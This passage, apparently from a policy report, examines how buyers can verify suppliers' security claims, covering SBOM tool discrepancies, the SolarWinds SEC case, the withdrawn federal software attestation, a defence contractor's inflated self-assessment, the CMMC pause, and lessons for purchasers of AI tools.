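There is little research on whether certified suppliers suffer fewer breaches. One study of a related question, *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (2018), matched breaches from 2005 to 2015 with the reports on internal controls that listed US companies must file under a 2002 accounting law. It cites an industry estimate that only 3% to 30% of breaches become public, which makes it difficult to compare breach rates. Suppose 1,000 certified and 1,000 uncertified suppliers each suffer 100 breaches. If the certified suppliers disclose 30% of theirs and the others 3%, the public record shows 30 breaches for the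 certified group and 3 for the other, and certification looks harmful. A comparison could also make certification look more effective than it is, since well-run companies are probably more likely to seek a certificate.

### Different tools, different lists

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the packages of code that make up a product, many of them written by outsiders. When someone discovers a flaw in one package, a buyer with a good list can tell at once whether the product is affected. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers to produce SBOMs from December 2027, though not to give them to customers.

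Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested three widely used SBOM tools on 3,326 open-source projects written in the programming languages JavaScript and Rust. They compared each tool's list with the project's lockfile, which records the exact version of every package the project installs. The share of packages each tool found varied enormously:

| Tool | JavaScript | Rust |
|---|---|---|
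| cdxgen | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Syft | 43.8% | 100% |
| Trivy | 32.7% | 83.9% |

Much of the difference comes from how the tools define a component. In one JavaScript project, Syft listed all 2,249 packages that the finished program uses and none of the 4,930 that only its developers use. It therefore scored 31%, although a buyer who cared only about the running program would have missed nothing. But Syft includes developers' packages when a project uses certain other installation tools, so a buyer can't assume that two Syft lists follow the same rule.

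Other differences are plain errors or gaps. cdxgen skipped every lockfile in a folder named "examples". When Prado and colleagues removed the lockfiles, Syft and Trivy produced empty lists, which a buyer could mistake for a product with no outside components. All three tools recorded component names and version numbers almost perfectly, but none recorded a component's supplier, which US government guidance has treated as a minimum element since 2021.

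These differences affect the warnings that buyers receive. *Impacts of Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) Generation on Vulnerability Detection* examined 2,313 Docker images, files that contain a program and what it needs to run. When only the SBOM tool and format changed, the number of known flaws reported in the same software varied widely. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites a comparison in which nine tools reported between 17 and 332 vulnerable components in one application. Rosso (2025) found that several programs that check SBOMs for flaws fail on valid SBOMs without reporting an error, so the buyer sees a clean result.

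*Software Dark Matter* recommends independently checking the software bill of materials (SBOM) by comparing it with the files in the deployed product. This exposes any file the SBOM does not account for.

### The SolarWinds Security Statement

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. In December 2020, the company disclosed that attackers had hidden malicious code in Orion updates, which thousands of customers had installed. For several years, SolarWinds had published a Security Statement for customers on its website, describing practices such as limiting employees' access by role, enforcing password rules and testing products for weaknesses.

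The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. It alleged that they had misled investors and that internal documents contradicted the company's Security Statement, particularly on access controls and passwords.

In July 2024, a federal judge dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds but let the fraud claims about the Security Statement continue. Perkins Coie's *SEC Dismisses Cyber Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds and CISO* says the judge treated the company's other public statements from before the attack as "puffery", praise too vague to support a fraud claim. The judge also rejected claims about how SolarWinds had reported the attack, and held that the rules on internal accounting controls do not cover cybersecurity.

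The SEC never proved the remaining claims. *SolarWinds Dismissed* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) reports that the SEC agreed in a joint statement of facts that SolarWinds did implement practices described in the Security Statement, including role-based access and password complexity. The two sides announced a settlement in principle in July 2025, but it was not completed. On 20 November 2025, they agreed to end the case permanently. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) describes the decision as an exercise of the agency's discretion.

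So no court decided whether the Security Statement was false. The SEC's allegation and its later concession may both be partly right, since a company can have a password rule and still break it on some servers. A buyer who reads "we enforce strong passwords" should ask which systems the sentence covers and what exceptions there are. The buyer should ask the same questions about an AI vendor's claim that it tests its models for bias.

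The case was also about investors, and customers were not parties to it. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds* that SolarWinds published the statement for customers almost a year before it sold shares to the public, which would have made intent to deceive investors hard to prove. Customers who want their own remedy are better off putting the supplier's claims into the contract.

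### The federal attestation and its withdrawal

In May 2021, after the SolarWinds attack, President Biden ordered stricter security for software that the government buys. A 2022 OMB memo then required agencies to obtain a signed declaration from the producers of certain software before using it. The government's cybersecurity agency published a common form for these declarations in 2024. A senior company representative signed it to declare that the producer followed listed practices, such as building its software in protected environments and checking it for vulnerabilities, and no outsider had to confirm this.

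OMB withdrew the requirement on 23 January 2026. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), it called the processes "unproven and burdensome" and argued that they put compliance ahead of real security investment. It also said they had diverted agencies from writing requirements suited to their own needs and had ignored insecure hardware. Each agency must still keep an inventory of its software and hardware and have its own policies for checking them. Agencies may keep using the form and may include a right to an SBOM in their contracts.

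The argument for letting agencies decide, as with the NIST framework, is that harm depends on the setting. A single form sets the same requirements for a public weather site and a store of tax records. A careless producer also risks little by signing a form that no one checks.

In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Steve Lipner, who runs the industry group SAFECode, disputes the claim about burden. He writes that SAFECode's members were mainly concerned that the form covered only some of the practices NIST recommends. He thinks a company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements anyway. If so, the burden fell mostly on companies without such a programme, which were the ones agencies most needed to identify.

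The withdrawal may not save suppliers much work either. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) predicts more uncertainty for companies that sell to the government, because each agency now decides what to ask for instead of following a standard process.

OMB was right that nobody had shown the attestation improved security. But collection began only in 2024, which left little time to find out, and OMB gave no evidence that separate agency policies work better. ONC used a similar argument to abolish hospital model cards less than two years after they became mandatory.

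### A perfect score that auditors put at minus 170

The Pentagon has more experience than most buyers in checking suppliers' claims against the facts. Contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified defence information must meet 110 security requirements and report a score. The score starts at 110 and falls for each requirement they miss, to a minimum of –203. The Code of Federal Regulations' *NIST SP 800–171 DoD Assessment Requirements* (2022) assigns "Low" confidence to any score that contractors calculate themselves.

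LOGZONE, an Alabama logistics company with two Navy contracts, gave itself a security score of 110, but government assessors scored it at –170. In June 2026, it agreed to pay $507,144 to settle allegations under the False Claims Act, which penalises knowingly false claims for government money. The Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* notes that there was no finding of liability. According to Arnold & Porter's *Not So Perfect* (2026), LOGZONE had received about $682,000 under the contracts in the period concerned, so the settlement was roughly three quarters of that amount.

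One extreme case is weak evidence of how often contractors inflate their scores. By late 2024, government assessors had examined 357 companies, according to the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024). They chose companies by priority, not at random, so even the full results would not give a reliable industry-wide error rate. An earlier audit by the DoD Office of Inspector General (2022) found contractors that had left inactive accounts open or hard drives unencrypted, and attributed this to contracting officers not verifying compliance.

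The Pentagon created the CMMC programme to move away from self-attestation. Contractors at the lowest of its three levels assess themselves, and the government assesses those at the highest. Many at the middle level would have had to hire an outside assessor every three years. The Pentagon estimated that 8,350 medium and large organisations would need one.

In July 2026, the Pentagon suspended the phase of its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) that would have introduced outside assessments, saying they would cost companies too much. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that more than half of the over 1,100 responses to a consultation supported the pause, and that critics stressed the cost to small businesses. The responses came from the companies that would have paid for the assessments. Until the review ends, the Pentagon will rely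 on self-assessments and some government checks.

The Cyber AB, which accredits the outside assessors, says there is "absolutely no substitute" for third-party verification and that self-assessment has already failed in the defence industry. It has an obvious interest in the programme, but the LOGZONE scores support its claim about self-assessment. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a survey by CyberSheath, a company that sells compliance services, found that 65% of contractors were highly confident in their self-assessed readiness, but only 1% considered themselves fully ready for a CMMC assessment.

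### What AI buyers could copy

Random spot checks have the best evidence behind them. In the Gujarat experiment, repeat measurements were one of several changes that together made auditors far more truthful. The GovAI Coalition could draw 20 of every 200 completed FactSheets at random and ask those vendors to demonstrate their answers. If 30% of the FactSheets contained a false statement that a demonstration would expose, the chance of finding none in the 20 would be less than one in a thousand. The sample would also give the coalition a first estimate of how many of the other 180 contain such statements.

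Buyers could also copy the "Low" confidence grade with almost no extra work. A register of AI systems could list the source of evidence for each risk tier, so that readers could tell a vendor's own label from one that someone had tested. cdxgen does something similar for software components, giving a confidence of 1.0 to a package found in a lockfile and 0.25 to one inferred from a file name.

The SBOM studies give standard formats only limited support, because a common layout lets software read the lists but doesn't make them comparable unless their makers agree on what belongs in them. An AI buyer that requests a list of components should therefore ask for every outside model and its version, including models that the tool calls over the internet. OMB advises agencies that request a cloud platform's SBOM to ask for one that covers the running environment. For a hiring tool, that would mean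 the model scoring applicants now, which may differ from the one in the sales demonstration.

Liability clearly has consequences for companies that authorities catch, but it is harder to tell whether it makes the others more honest, because nobody knows how many false scores go unnoticed. The False Claims Act protects only federal money, so a private employer would need its own contract terms. The SolarWinds ruling suggests writing them as specific claims that are either true or false, such as "the tool does not order search results by estimated suitability", rather than statements like "We are committed to fairness", which is probably puffery.

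Requiring vendors to update their statements has the least evidence behind it, but the argument for it is strong. The SolarWinds attackers reached customers through routine updates to Orion, so even an accurate assessment of an earlier version would not have covered the malicious code. Under CMMC, a senior official must affirm every year that the company still complies, or its status lapses. A year is too long for an AI tool whose vendor can replace the underlying model overnight. A contract could make the vendor's statements expire whenever the model version changes, and let the buyer suspend payment until the vendor signs them again.
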